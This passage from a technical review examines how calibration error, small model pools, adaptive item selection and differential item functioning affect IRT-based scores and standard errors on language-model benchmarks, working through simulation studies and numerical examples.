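These rough figures are upper limits within the Rasch model, because many items on a real benchmark are too easy or too hard for a given model to contribute the full 0.25. Related models in the pool have the opposite effect, making the true values higher. The MMLU-Pro row is extreme because 12,257 answers reduce the conditional standard error to about 0.02, while 48 models leave the zero point uncertain by 0.14. An error of 0.14 pool standard deviations may be acceptable, but an evaluator who reports 0.02 is claiming much greater precision.

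### What simulations have measured

*The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery* (Cheng and Yuan, 2010) derives a corrected standard error for a single score, with the same two-part structure as above. Cheng and Yuan tested it on 40 items from a mathematics test, calibrated once on 2,000 simulated test takers and once on 200. They scored 200 simulated test takers at each of nine ability levels and compared the spread of the estimates with the average standard errors.

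| True ability | Spread, n = 2,000 | Conditional | Corrected | Spread, n = 200 | Conditional | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The conditional standard error was about right in the middle of the scale and 21% to 40% too small at −2, 1.5 and 2. Cheng and Yuan conclude that the correction matters most for people with very high or very low ability.

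But calibration error probably isn't the main reason for the shortfall at the extremes. Its variance should be about ten times smaller with 2,000 test takers than with 200, yet the spread at an ability of 2 was 0.86 with either number. The test was easy, with no item harder than 0.8, so the most able test takers could get everything right. Cheng and Yuan assigned those who did an ability of 4, which widens the spread however good the calibration is.

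The close match in the middle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 200 test takers at a given ability were scored against the same calibration. An error in the zero point therefore moved their estimates together and did not change their spread. The corrected standard error does include that error. With 200 calibration test takers, the shared term 1/200 alone would raise a standard error from 0.22 to 0.23, which is the increase in the table.

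A design that recalibrates in every run avoids this problem. *Estimability before accuracy* (Özdemir, 2026) simulated classes of 40 to 200 students answering 20 items, with 100 repetitions per condition, and fitted the 2PL each time. With 40 students and no missing answers, fewer than half of the runs produced a usable fit. Among the usable fits, the typical error in an item's discrimination was 1.29, although the true values lay between 1 and 2. With 200 students, the typical error was 0.36.

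Yet the typical error in the students' abilities was only 12% larger with 40 students than with 200 (0.446 against 0.399). The shared errors account for much of the increase. Averaged over a standard normal population, (1 + θ²/2)/n is 0.0375 for 40 students and 0.0075 for 200, a difference of 0.03. The squared error in Özdemir's simulations was 0.04 higher with 40 students than with 200. The comparison is approximate because the results exclude failed fits and the students scored also supplied the calibration data.

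Calibration error made little difference in Özdemir's result because the test was short. With 20 items, a student's own answers left a squared error of about 0.16, and calibration error added another 0.04. On a benchmark with 1,000 items, the same 0.04 could be most of the total error.

### Comparing and ranking models

Many leaderboard users care more about whether one model beats another than about where a model sits on an absolute scale. Much of the omitted error doesn't affect that comparison, because an error in the zero point shifts the scores of all models scored against the same calibration by the same amount.

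In the 30-model example, when two models of similar ability answer the same 100 items, the independent difficulty errors cancel almost completely, and the estimated difference in ability has a standard error of 0.283. If the models answer separate sets of 100 items, those errors no longer cancel, but the standard error rises only to 0.288. An evaluator can therefore compare average models reasonably well even with a very small pool, as long as the errors are independent across items.

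Errors in the unit don't cancel, because they stretch or shrink every gap between models. If two models differ by 1, a 13% error in the unit changes the estimated gap by 0.13. With 1,000 well-matched items per model, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.09 to 0.16 when this error is included. The error affects the size of the gap but not the ranking, because stretching or shrinking the scale preserves the order of the models.

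Rankings can be even more robust to errors in the item parameters. In a Rasch model where everyone answers the same items, the ability estimate rises with the number of right answers, whatever the difficulty estimates are. The ranking by ability therefore always matches the ranking by accuracy, even if the difficulty estimates are badly wrong.

The 2PL ranks models by the weighted score ∑ aⱼyⱼ, using the estimated discriminations. Errors in the discriminations can therefore change the order, although errors in the difficulties still can't when all models answer the same items. Suppose two equally able models answer 100 items with a true discrimination of 1.5, and each passes 20 items that the other fails, so they should tie. If the discrimination estimates have independent errors of about 0.6, as in Özdemir's runs with 100 students, the weighted scores will typically differ by 0.6 × √40,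 or 3.8. Dividing by the total information of about 45 gives a gap of 0.08 in ability. Randomness in the two models' answers alone gives that gap a standard error of 0.21, so calibration error would mainly reorder models that are too close to separate anyway.

When models answer different items, as in an adaptive test, the difficulty estimates also affect how the models rank. The risk of misranking is greatest when a whole group of items have the same error in their difficulty estimates. This may happen with hard items if only a few related models in the calibration set could solve any of them.

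Evaluators may also struggle to estimate how uncertain the discriminations are. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to a neural-network version of IRT for language model benchmarks, checked predicted probabilities against held-out answers. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates was 0.05 to 0.07 when the method allowed for uncertainty in ability alone, but 0.18 to 0.26 when it sampled difficulty and discrimination together. Using ten times as much fitting data didn't reduce the larger gap. Sampling difficulty alone brought it down to about 0.08, so the final version keeps each discrimination at a single value. Its intervals therefore leave out error in the discriminations, which can change a 2PL ranking.

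### Why adaptive tests favor overestimated items

In the cases so far, the choice of items has not depended on the errors in their parameters. In adaptive testing it does, because the test favors items with high estimated information, which grows with the square of the estimated discrimination. Items whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration are therefore more likely to be chosen, and the chosen items' errors no longer average zero. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, treat it as a case of a general statistical problem in which estimation error is part of the reason the selected variables look best.

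Suppose every item in a large bank has a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest tenth of the estimates will average about 1.53. An evaluator who uses only those items will overstate their information by a factor of 2.3 and report a standard error that is 35% too small. If the test stops when the reported standard error reaches 0.10, the correct standard error is about 0.15.

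The ability estimate itself is less affected, because adaptive tests choose items close to the model's ability, where an error in discrimination has little first-order effect. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found this pattern in simulations with a three-parameter IRT model. They calibrated banks of 197 and 788 items on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people, then ran adaptive tests of 20 to 40 items. The tests overstated their precision by up to 40% over broad ranges of ability, but the actual errors in ability showed no comparable effect. Precision was overstated more when the calibration sample was smaller or the bank was large relative to the test.

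AI benchmarks are less favorable in both respects. The largest bank in those simulations had about 39 times as many items as the test, whereas MMLU's 14,000 questions are 140 times as many as a 100-question test would use. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on 102 models, a fifth of the smallest sample that Olea and colleagues considered. The priors in Hofmann and colleagues' Bayesian calibration should restrain the most extreme estimates, but they're unlikely to remove the problem.

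The split-half test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives an idea of how much uncertainty is left out for language models. Even with priors, the most discriminating items in the first half of the models kept only 68% (AdvBench) and 76% (HarmBench) of their discrimination in the second half. If the second half gives the more accurate estimates, the standard errors for a test made of those items should be 47% (AdvBench) and 32% (HarmBench) larger than those from the first calibration. Without priors, they should be about three times as large.

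*Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* found a correlation of 0.82 between the estimated discriminations of a health questionnaire's items and the standard errors of those estimates, so the items that looked most discriminating also had the least certain estimates. Lowering the highest estimates by one or two standard errors would hardly have changed the items' ranking, so the test would keep choosing the same items. But the information from those items could still be overestimated, and so could the precision of every score.

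Evaluators can reduce the problem by changing how they select items. Olea and colleagues describe a comparison by Willse in which two selection rules gave nearly unbiased estimates of information. One picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate and ignores discrimination. The other uses the less discriminating items first and the more discriminating ones later. Willse also tried calibrating the bank twice, using one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score them. For AI benchmarks, that would mean splitting an already small pool in half.

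A test that ignores discrimination needs more items for the same real precision. This applies to the adaptive tests of Truong and colleagues and of Balkır and colleagues, but because they use Rasch-type curves, they can't favor items whose discriminations are overestimated. However, if the items differ in discrimination as much as they do on the safety benchmarks, a Rasch model gives the wrong information for most of them, which can also make its standard errors wrong.

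## Do the corrections work when few models are used for calibration?

Calibrating on more models reduces calibration error, but evaluators often have only a few dozen. They can still try to correct each new model's score, either by shifting it to remove the expected bias or by widening its interval. Both corrections rely on an estimate of how wrong the item parameters may be, and that estimate comes from the same few models as the parameters.

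### Correcting an individual score

Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction in 2011 that shifts the score. It builds on the weighted likelihood estimate (WLE), a version of maximum likelihood that removes most of the bias of short tests and stays finite when a model gets everything right. The WLE treats the item parameters as known, so the correction subtracts the bias that calibration error is expected to cause:

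corrected θ̂ = θ̂ − (D + J) / I

I is the test information. D contains the effect of systematic errors in the item parameters, and J contains the effect of random errors, which don't cancel completely because the item curves aren't straight lines. Suppose a model's ability is 2 above the difficulty of its items, the items' true discrimination is 1, and the calibration overestimates discriminations by 0.1 on average. Then D/I is −0.2, so the score is 0.2 too low on average, and the correction adds 0.2 back.

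For each item, the analyst needs the estimates of a and b, the variances and covariance of their errors, and their biases. Standard software reports everything except the biases, which the analyst has to estimate by resampling. The formula corrects the average calibration error over many possible pools. It can't adjust for a pool that is unusually strong, so the error in the zero point remains. It also doesn't provide a standard error.

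After a Bayesian calibration, the analyst can instead score the new model once under each saved draw of the item parameters. The corrected variance is the average squared conditional standard error plus the variance of the scores across draws. If the conditional standard error averages 0.20 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, the corrected standard error is √(0.20² + 0.18²), or about 0.27. This correction is accurate only if the draws spread as widely as the real uncertainty about the items.

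Each score should use item parameters that all come from the same MCMC draw. Some draws place all difficulties a little higher and others a little lower, and the score reflects this shared error only if the parameters are drawn together. Fast algorithms for adaptive tests update the ability estimate after each answer and draw parameters only for the latest item, which treats the items' errors as independent. In the earlier example with 30 calibration models and 1,000 items, that shortcut would give a standard error of about 0.065 instead of 0.19.

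An analyst without a Bayesian calibration can resample the models (the bootstrap). The analyst draws 30 models with replacement from a pool of 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalibrates the items on this sample and rescores the new model's unchanged answers. After a few hundred rounds, the variance of the scores estimates the contribution of calibration error, and the analyst adds the squared conditional standard error to get the total error variance. This requires the original table of answers and a program fast enough to recalibrate the items hundreds of times.

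Each refit sets the mean ability of its own pool to 0, so the bootstrap includes the error in the zero point. An organization that defines its scale by the original 30 models should convert every refit back to that scale before comparing scores.

Resampling a small pool of models makes extreme answer patterns more common. If 2 of 30 models pass an item, about 13% of the resampled pools contain neither of them, and the item's difficulty then has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. If only 1 of 12 models passes, 35% of the resampled pools leave it out. Discarding those fits makes the calibration look more certain than it is. Adding a prior keeps them usable, but the estimated error then depends partly on the prior. The bootstrap also assumes that the models are independent, which is false for related models.

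### Evidence from resampling

Takayama and Shimizu tested bootstrap standard errors for item parameters in simulations with 100 items and 25 to 1,000 respondents. For each number of respondents, they generated 100 datasets and resampled the respondents in each dataset 200 times. The resulting standard errors closely matched the actual spread of the estimates for all numbers of respondents tested.

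This is the best evidence for resampling at the pool sizes common in AI work, but the conditions were favorable. Each simulated model answered every item five times, so fewer items would have split the pool perfectly than on most benchmarks, which record one answer. The comparison also covers only the datasets that the researchers retained. They set the scale using the average item parameters instead of the average ability, which removes the error in the zero point from the comparison. Accurate standard errors for items also don't guarantee accurate intervals for a new model's score.

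*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies a simpler check to real data. It calibrates items on 12 models, then repeats the calibration 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or more on average for every benchmark, which the paper presents as evidence that 12 models are enough for stable estimates.

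However, each pair of calibrations shares 11 of its 12 models. If difficulty is measured by the share of models that fail an item, the correlation would be about √(11/12), or 0.96, even if all items were equally hard and their measured difficulties differed only by noise. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.972 implies that difficulties from two separate pools of 12 models would correlate at only about 0.36, and a correlation of 0.99 implies about 0.78. Leave-one-out results are still useful, but the analyst has to scale up the changes to get the standard error, which with 12 models is about 3.3 times the typical change from removing one.

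Some researchers resample items instead of models. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies IRT to the criteria that judges use to grade open-ended answers, treating each criterion as an item. In one set of tasks with 15 systems, Gemini had an estimated ability of 3.80, with a 95% interval from 3.62 to 3.91. The interval comes from resampling the criteria, so it shows how much the score depends on the choice of criteria when the 15 systems stay the same. If those systems are a sample from a wider population, the zero point alone has a standard error of 1/√15, or 0.26. That would mean a margin of about half a unit on either side, several times the reported margin.

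### A simulated adaptive test

Fink and colleagues compared conventional scoring with three corrections in simulated adaptive tests. The item bank had 300 items that followed the 2PL, each calibrated on 100, 300 or 500 answers. Each calibration respondent answered 30 items, so these conditions required 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 respondents. They then gave adaptive tests of 20, 30 or 40 items to 1,000 simulated test takers at each of 13 ability levels between −3 and 3.

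The last column of the table shows how much each correction reduced bias in the most extreme cases.

| Method | Calibration | Scoring | Item selection | Reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Marginal maximum likelihood | WLE | Highest information at the estimated parameters | |
| Corrected WLE | Marginal maximum likelihood, with 5,000 bootstrap replications | Corrected WLE | Same as conventional | 33% |
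| Corrected WLE with averaged information | Same as corrected WLE | Corrected WLE | Highest information averaged over random draws of ability and item parameters | 69% |
| Bayesian | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Posterior, using draws of item parameters | Highest information averaged over posterior draws | 84% |

With 100 answers per item, ignoring calibration error biased scores substantially, by up to 40% of a standard deviation of ability in the most extreme cases. If the reductions in the table apply to a bias of 0.40, they leave about 0.27, 0.12 and 0.06. With 300 or 500 answers per item, the two versions of the corrected WLE were hardly less biased than conventional scoring, while the Bayesian scores had almost no bias.

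The corrections also reduced the mean squared error, mostly for test takers with abilities below −1 or above 1. The Bayesian method did best in every condition, and it was about as accurate with 100 answers per item as with 300 or 500. Across the simulation, the choice of method affected squared error about as much as test length did, but test length had little effect on bias.

Averaging the information helps because a steep item is informative only in a narrow range of abilities. If the estimated ability or difficulty is slightly wrong, much of that information disappears, and the average reflects this. But averaging doesn't penalize uncertainty in the discrimination *a* itself, because information grows with a², and the average of a² over the draws is larger than the square of the average a.

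Fink and colleagues measured bias and squared error, but not interval coverage or how standard errors compared with the actual spread of the scores. Their simulation therefore can't confirm their conclusion that the Bayesian method corrects standard errors that are too small. They do cite earlier work by van der Linden and Ren in which a similar algorithm gave more reliable standard errors than conventional adaptive testing.

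It is also unclear how much of the Bayesian method's advantage comes from drawing item parameters. Unlike the other methods, it used hierarchical priors in calibration, which pull extreme item estimates towards the average, and a prior on ability in scoring. The simulation did not test hierarchical calibration with fixed item parameters, which would have separated these effects.

The smallest condition only partly resembles an AI calibration pool. Both it and Hofmann and colleagues' pool of 102 language models give about 100 answers per item, so the item-specific errors might be similar. But 1,000 respondents leave an error of only about 0.03 in the zero point, compared with 0.10 for 102 models. The simulation's Bayesian algorithm leaves out this shared error because it updates scores item by item. This hardly matters with 1,000 respondents and at most 40 items, but it would on a benchmark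 with 100 models and thousands of items.

### Do calibration programs work with few models?

A correction can't work well if the calibration program gives poor estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods that recent benchmark studies use: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural network. They used item parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks to simulate tables of answers under three IRT models, with 18,000 conditions in total.

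Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that scaled could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both problems are common in AI evaluation, where a benchmark may have thousands of items and the pool of models may split into a weak cluster and a strong one.

This limits the available corrections. MCMC provides the posterior draws that Bayesian scoring needs, but it may be too slow for the full benchmark. Variational inference is faster because it replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often one that treats the parameters as independent. The simpler distribution tends to understate the uncertainty, so draws from it may not widen a score's interval enough.

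Qu and colleagues found that py-irt, which uses variational inference, was much less accurate than the other methods they tested, and left it out of their analysis of real benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses py-irt only for the Rasch model and fits models with discrimination parameters by penalized maximum likelihood.

The neural method that Jiang and colleagues compared is PSN-IRT, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues presented in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025). One network converts each AI model's identity into an ability, and another converts each item's identity into four parameters: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate and a ceiling on the chance of success. An IRT formula calculates the probability of a right answer from the ability and the item parameters, and training adjusts both networks to fit the observed answers.

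Zhou and colleagues trained PSN-IRT on 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. It predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for a maximum likelihood fit of the same formula. PSN-IRT also ranked the models identically on two halves of the test answers. The maximum likelihood rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.97, which means only one of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

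Retraining the networks on random subsets of 30%, 50% or 70% of the items produced item parameters that correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. All of these fits used the same 12 models, so the correlations don't measure how much the parameters would change with a different pool of models. Each item's four parameters depend directly on no more than 12 right-or-wrong answers. Twelve answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so most of the 41,871 items must have the same pattern as some other item. When two items share a pattern, any difference between their estimated parameters can't come from the models' answers to those items.

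### Why good predictions don't justify fixing the discriminations

PSN-IRT gives a single value for each parameter. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* also estimates their uncertainty with the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained estimates. The more a small change in a parameter worsens the fit, the narrower the distribution is. To save computation, the method applies the approximation only to the last layer of each network, and treats the item parameters as known when it calculates the uncertainty in ability.

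The paper used 12 models and 29,309 items and tested the uncertainty on 5,000 held-out answers. Predicted success rates were close to the observed ones unless difficulty and discrimination varied together, in which case they were too close to 50%. The paper attributes this to the IRT formula, which multiplies discrimination by difficulty. A normal approximation handles that product badly, so the paper fixes the discriminations.

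The poor predictions show that the normal approximation is wrong for these parameters, but they don't show that the discriminations are known precisely. Suppose an item's answers are compatible with any discrimination from 2 to 10, and the best estimate is 4. For an AI model 1 unit above the item's difficulty, the predicted success rate changes with the way the analyst treats the discrimination:

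| Treatment of the discrimination | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 98% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10 | 98% |
| Normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 3 | 87% |

The normal distribution does badly because it gives weight to values that the answers rule out, including a 9% chance of a negative discrimination, which would mean that more able models do worse. Fixing the discrimination at 4 restores the prediction, but so does the wide range from 2 to 10, so the prediction can't show which is right. The difference matters for a standard error, because the item's maximum information, a²/4, is 4 at the fixed value but could be anything from 1 to 25 across the wide range.

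The paper's results for log loss, a measure of prediction error, support the same conclusion. The loss was 0.383 when difficulty and discrimination both varied, 0.293 when only difficulty varied, and 0.285 when every parameter was fixed. If better predictions justified treating discrimination as known, they would also justify treating difficulty as known.

The intervals for ability are also probably far too wide for comparing models, even though they leave out error in the item parameters. The method could separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with more than 95% confidence. The original pool ranges from small open models such as Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3, and with 29,309 answers per model, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 0.3 percentage points. It's hard to believe that so few pairs differ measurably on this benchmark.

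*Laplace-PSN-IRT* also tested whether averaging an item's information over the uncertainty in its difficulty improves item selection. Averaged information recovered the full-benchmark ranking better than point estimates in 8 of 10 comparisons, and did worse only on the shortest tests, which had 50 items. But neither method reliably beat random selection. The paper suggests this is because the full ranking came from the same item parameters and was easy to recover from almost any reasonable subset.

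### What the tests cover

The next table lists the smallest calibration in which researchers have tested each correction.

| Correction | Smallest calibration | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected WLE | 100 answers per item, 1,000 respondents in total | Bias and squared error of scores |
| Posterior draws of item parameters | 100 answers per item, 1,000 respondents in total | Bias and squared error of scores |
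| Cheng and Yuan's corrected standard error | 200 respondents | Average standard error against the spread of scores |
| Resampling the calibration models | 25 respondents with five answers per item | Standard errors of item parameters |
| Laplace approximation | 12 language models | Predictions of held-out answers |

Some evidence thus supports the corrections for an individual score when each item has 100 or more answers, but hardly any supports them with a few dozen models. None of these tests measured how often an interval for a new model's ability contains the true value. Kuha and Bakk measured coverage, but for structural parameters and with at least 200 respondents.

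A simulation could fill this gap. Each repetition would draw a fresh pool of 30 models, calibrate 1,000 items on it, score new models with each correction, and count how many intervals contain their true abilities.

Until then, evaluators can account for the largest error without any of these methods. For a score near the middle of a Rasch scale, they can add 1/n to the squared conditional standard error, as in the earlier 30-model example. This depends on the models being independent, but it doesn't require estimates of each item's error.

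### Simpler models and stronger priors

Evaluators can also avoid estimating parameters that a small pool can't determine. With 30 models of known ability, the estimated discrimination of a typical item with a = 1 would have a standard error of about 0.5. The Rasch model avoids this error by giving all items the same discrimination.

Chen and colleagues compared the Rasch model with the 2PL on six sets of grading criteria, five of which had only 6 or 15 systems. They used the AIC and the BIC, which penalize a model for each extra parameter. The Rasch model scored better on both in five of the six sets. Small pools may not contain enough data to estimate differences in discrimination, so this result doesn't show that the items discriminate equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested for equal discrimination with up to 192 models and rejected it on every benchmark. On small leaderboards,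 Chen and colleagues credit IRT with choosing items of suitable difficulty, but don't claim that it recovers individual discriminations precisely.

If the discriminations do differ, the Rasch model biases the scores, and adding items doesn't remove the bias. Suppose all items have a difficulty of 0, half have a discrimination of 2 and half have 0.5, and the Rasch model assigns 1 to all of them. Two AI models both have an ability of 1. The first gets only the items with a discrimination of 2, passes 88% of them and receives a score of 2. The second gets only the items with a discrimination of 0.5, passes 62% and receives a score of 0.5. If both had answered the same items, their expected scores would have been equal. The Rasch model is therefore safer when every AI model answers the same items than when the items differ between AI models.

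A prior on the discriminations is a compromise between a free 2PL and the Rasch model. Chen and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each discrimination is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About 95% of discriminations should then lie between 0.38 and 2.7, a sevenfold range, which is fairly close to the tenfold range that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found within safety benchmarks.

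With only 30 calibration models, this prior has a strong effect. For items of average difficulty, a true discrimination of 2 would typically be estimated at about 1.6, and one of 0.5 at about 0.8. The first item's maximum information would appear 39% too low, and the second's would appear to be 2.7 times its true value. The reported standard errors would therefore be too large for a test made up mainly of steep items and too small for one made up of flat items.

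The same pull towards the average helps when a test selects items for their high estimated discrimination. If the prior matches the real distribution of discriminations, the posterior mean is right on average even for the selected items. Hierarchical calibration, as in Fink and colleagues' Bayesian method, estimates that distribution from the items. A benchmark with thousands of items may allow a good estimate of the spread of discriminations even when the estimate for each item is poor.

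Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item intercept, which is −ab. Their split-half test, described earlier, supports such priors with just under 100 models in each half. The loss of discrimination that remained with the priors may overstate the problem, because the priors also lowered the estimates in the second half. No comparable test covers pools of 30 models. An evaluator with a pool that small could repeat the analysis with different prior standard deviations, such as 0.25 and 1, to see how much the scores and intervals depend on the prior.

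Priors on difficulty can bias the scores of strong models. In the 30-model example, the difficulty estimate for an item with b = 3 had a variance of 0.56 if its discrimination was known. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would pull that estimate down to about 1.9. Because the prior pulls all very hard items in the same direction, the errors don't average out. A new model with an ability of 3, tested only on such items, would score about 1.1 too low. A hierarchical prior reduces this bias if most of the benchmark is hard, because it pulls estimates toward the benchmark's average difficulty, but it doesn't help with a few very hard items in an otherwise easy benchmark.

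Neither the Rasch model nor a prior on the items reduces the error in the zero point.

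## What happens when new models differ from the calibration models?

The corrections described so far all assume that each item's true difficulty and discrimination are the same for new models as for the calibration pool. If an item is easier or harder for a new model than for equally able models in the pool, the new model's score is biased, and allowing for sampling error doesn't remove the bias.

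Suppose item j's difficulty is δⱼ lower for the new model. By the same first-order reasoning as for calibration error, the estimated ability comes out too high by about

∑ⱼ (Iⱼ/I) · δⱼ

The number of pool models, n, doesn't appear in this sum, so a larger pool of the same kind leaves the bias unchanged. Adding items reduces the bias only if their shifts cancel out. If they don't, the standard error still shrinks, and the interval narrows around a wrong value. A nominal 95% interval contains the true ability 83% of the time if the bias equals one standard error, and 48% of the time if it equals two.

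Statistical tests can detect only changes in the relative difficulty of items, not a shift that affects every item equally. If all items became 0.3 easier for a new generation of models, the answers would look exactly as if the models were 0.3 more able.

### Items that favor one model family

Psychometricians call such changes differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when test takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing it. The groups can be model families or generations. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, they are language versions of the same benchmark.

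*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) tested for DIF between model families. The study calibrated MMLU's 14,042 questions on 1,000 open-weight models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and applied the Mantel–Haenszel test. This test groups models of similar ability, compares two families' odds of answering an item correctly within each group, and combines the comparisons. DIF is conventionally classed as negligible (A), moderate (B) or large (C). Category B starts at a log-odds difference of about 0.43, which would change a 50% chance of a correct answer to roughly 40% or 60%.

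With 319 Llama models as the reference group, 43% of the items fell into B or C for Mixtral models, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. The test treats models as independent, although many models in a family derive from the same base model. Some of the flagged items may therefore reflect which facts one base model happened to learn, but the pool's difficulty estimates for those items are still wrong for that family.

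If the shifts in item difficulty are unrelated across items, they have little effect on scores from a long test. When the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 per item, their average over 100 equally informative items has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with a conditional standard error of at least 0.20 in the Rasch model. Shifts in the same direction are more serious. If coding items supply 30% of the information and are 1.0 easier for a family trained heavily on code, that family's scores rise by about 0.3, however long the test is. The family is better at coding, but a single ability no longer describes it, and its score depends on how many coding items the benchmark contains.

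### Changes between generations

Paquin and Jain also calibrated MMLU separately on 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and on 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.832. Estimation noise limited the highest correlation they could have expected to 0.967, so the observed correlation was 86% of that maximum. If 0.86 is the correlation between the underlying difficulties, the early difficulties explain about 74% of the variance in the recent ones.

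The remaining 26% may not all be real change. Weak early models probably guessed on many hard questions, and the 2PL doesn't account for guessing. The early group also came from only three families, so differences between generations may partly reflect differences between families. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who had calibrated on the early models would have scored the recent ones with the wrong difficulties.

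When Paquin and Jain instead split the 1,000 models into random halves, the difficulties correlated at 0.992. They conclude that the sampling of models adds little error to the estimates. This is true for models like those on the leaderboard, but the 1,000 entries reduce to 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. A random split puts relatives of the same base model in both halves. If that base model can answer an obscure question, its descendants answer it correctly in both halves, and both calibrations rate the question as easier. This raises the correlation, even though a new family wouldn't share the advantage. The 0.992 therefore doesn't measure whether the difficulties would hold for a generation of models that neither half contains.

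Paquin and Jain call the redundancy harmless for item parameters, but it reduces the effective number of models. If a pool of n models consists of families of k members, and abilities within a family correlate at ρ, the average ability is only as precise as it would be with

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 50 families of 20, that is about 55 models if ρ is 0.9 and 95 if ρ is 0.5. The standard error of the zero point is then 0.13 or 0.10 instead of 0.03. For an item's difficulty, the relevant correlation is between relatives' answers to that item after allowing for their abilities, and it can differ from item to item.

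An evaluator can remove near-copies of models before calibrating. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two had right-or-wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Less similar models from the same family still remain after this filtering, so the evaluator should treat families as clusters when calculating standard errors.

### Adding a few models and refitting

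Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran another stability check in *RIDE*, a project that rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder for language models. They calibrated 2,000 problems on 35 models with a Rasch model, then refitted it after adding either two weaker models or five models of mixed strength. In both cases, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the original ones, and the Kendall correlations were 0.997 and 0.995 respectively.

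The two fits share 35 of at most 40 models, so overlap alone would produce close agreement, as in the leave-one-out check on 12 models. The overlap was probably larger, because RIDE's calibration normally includes 400 synthetic respondents generated from the original models' answers. A Kendall correlation of 0.995 means only about one pair of problems in 400 changed order, which would be surprising if the fits used only 35 to 40 answers per problem. If the check kept the synthetic respondents, the five new models made up about 1% of the respondents. All five also came from developers already in the pool.

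Another result in *RIDE* is better evidence about the effect of an unrepresentative pool. When Li, Xu and colleagues calibrated on 11 Qwen models alone, the estimated difficulties correlated with human ratings at 0.28, compared with 0.34 for all 35 models without synthetic respondents. Part of the drop may come from having fewer models, and human ratings are an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is for AI.

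### A pool with too many strong models

Evaluators may add strong models to a pool so that hard items get some right answers. Researchers in human testing similarly add patients to a general-population sample. Smits (2015), in *On the effect of adding clinical samples to validation studies*, simulated what happens if the calibration doesn't account for the added patients.

The simulated questionnaire had 40 items with five answer categories, and each calibration sample had 1,500 people. In one condition, the most severe 10% of the population made up half the sample. Smits calibrated the items as if the sample were random, then again with weights of 0.2 for the oversampled people and 1.8 for the others. The table shows the results, where each error is the estimate minus the true value.

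| | Sampling ignored | Sampling weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in discrimination | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Average error in the four category difficulties | −0.64 to −1.10 | −0.05 to 0.00 |
| Average error in the trait score | −0.42 | 0.25 |
| Average standard error | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Average estimate for a true trait value of 2 | about 1 | about 2 |
| Correlation of estimated and true trait values | 0.982 | 0.982 |

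The error of 0.25 that remains with weights comes from people with low trait values. The items give little information about these people, and the prior pulls their scores upward. Across all conditions, ignoring the sampling scheme biased the item and trait estimates and generally made the standard errors too small.

The change of scale explains almost everything in the middle column. The enriched sample has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 1.18, and calibration resets these to 0 and 1. A true value of 2 becomes (2 − 0.78)/1.18, or 1.03. Discriminations rise by 18%, and standard errors fall by 15%. As Smits notes, an adaptive test that stops at a fixed standard error would stop too early. A threshold of 0.30 on the enriched scale corresponds to 0.35 on the intended one.

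For AI benchmarks, this bias matters if the evaluator reports ability as a number of standard deviations above the average model. Like other errors in the zero point and unit, it doesn't change the ranking of models. As the correlation of 0.982 shows, a good ranking can't confirm that a scale represents the intended population.

The ability distribution in a calibration pool can also have the wrong shape, which sometimes made item estimates unreliable in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. In *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, Lee (2026) fitted each of 504 human datasets twice, once assuming a normal distribution and once with a flexible one. In over half of them, the estimated distribution differed from the normal by at least 10 percentage points of cumulative probability somewhere on the scale. Switching distributions didn't always affect item estimates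 and individual scores together, so Lee recommends reporting the effect on each separately. All of these datasets had at least 500 people, and a pool of 100 AI models may be too small to estimate the shape well.

### Training on test items

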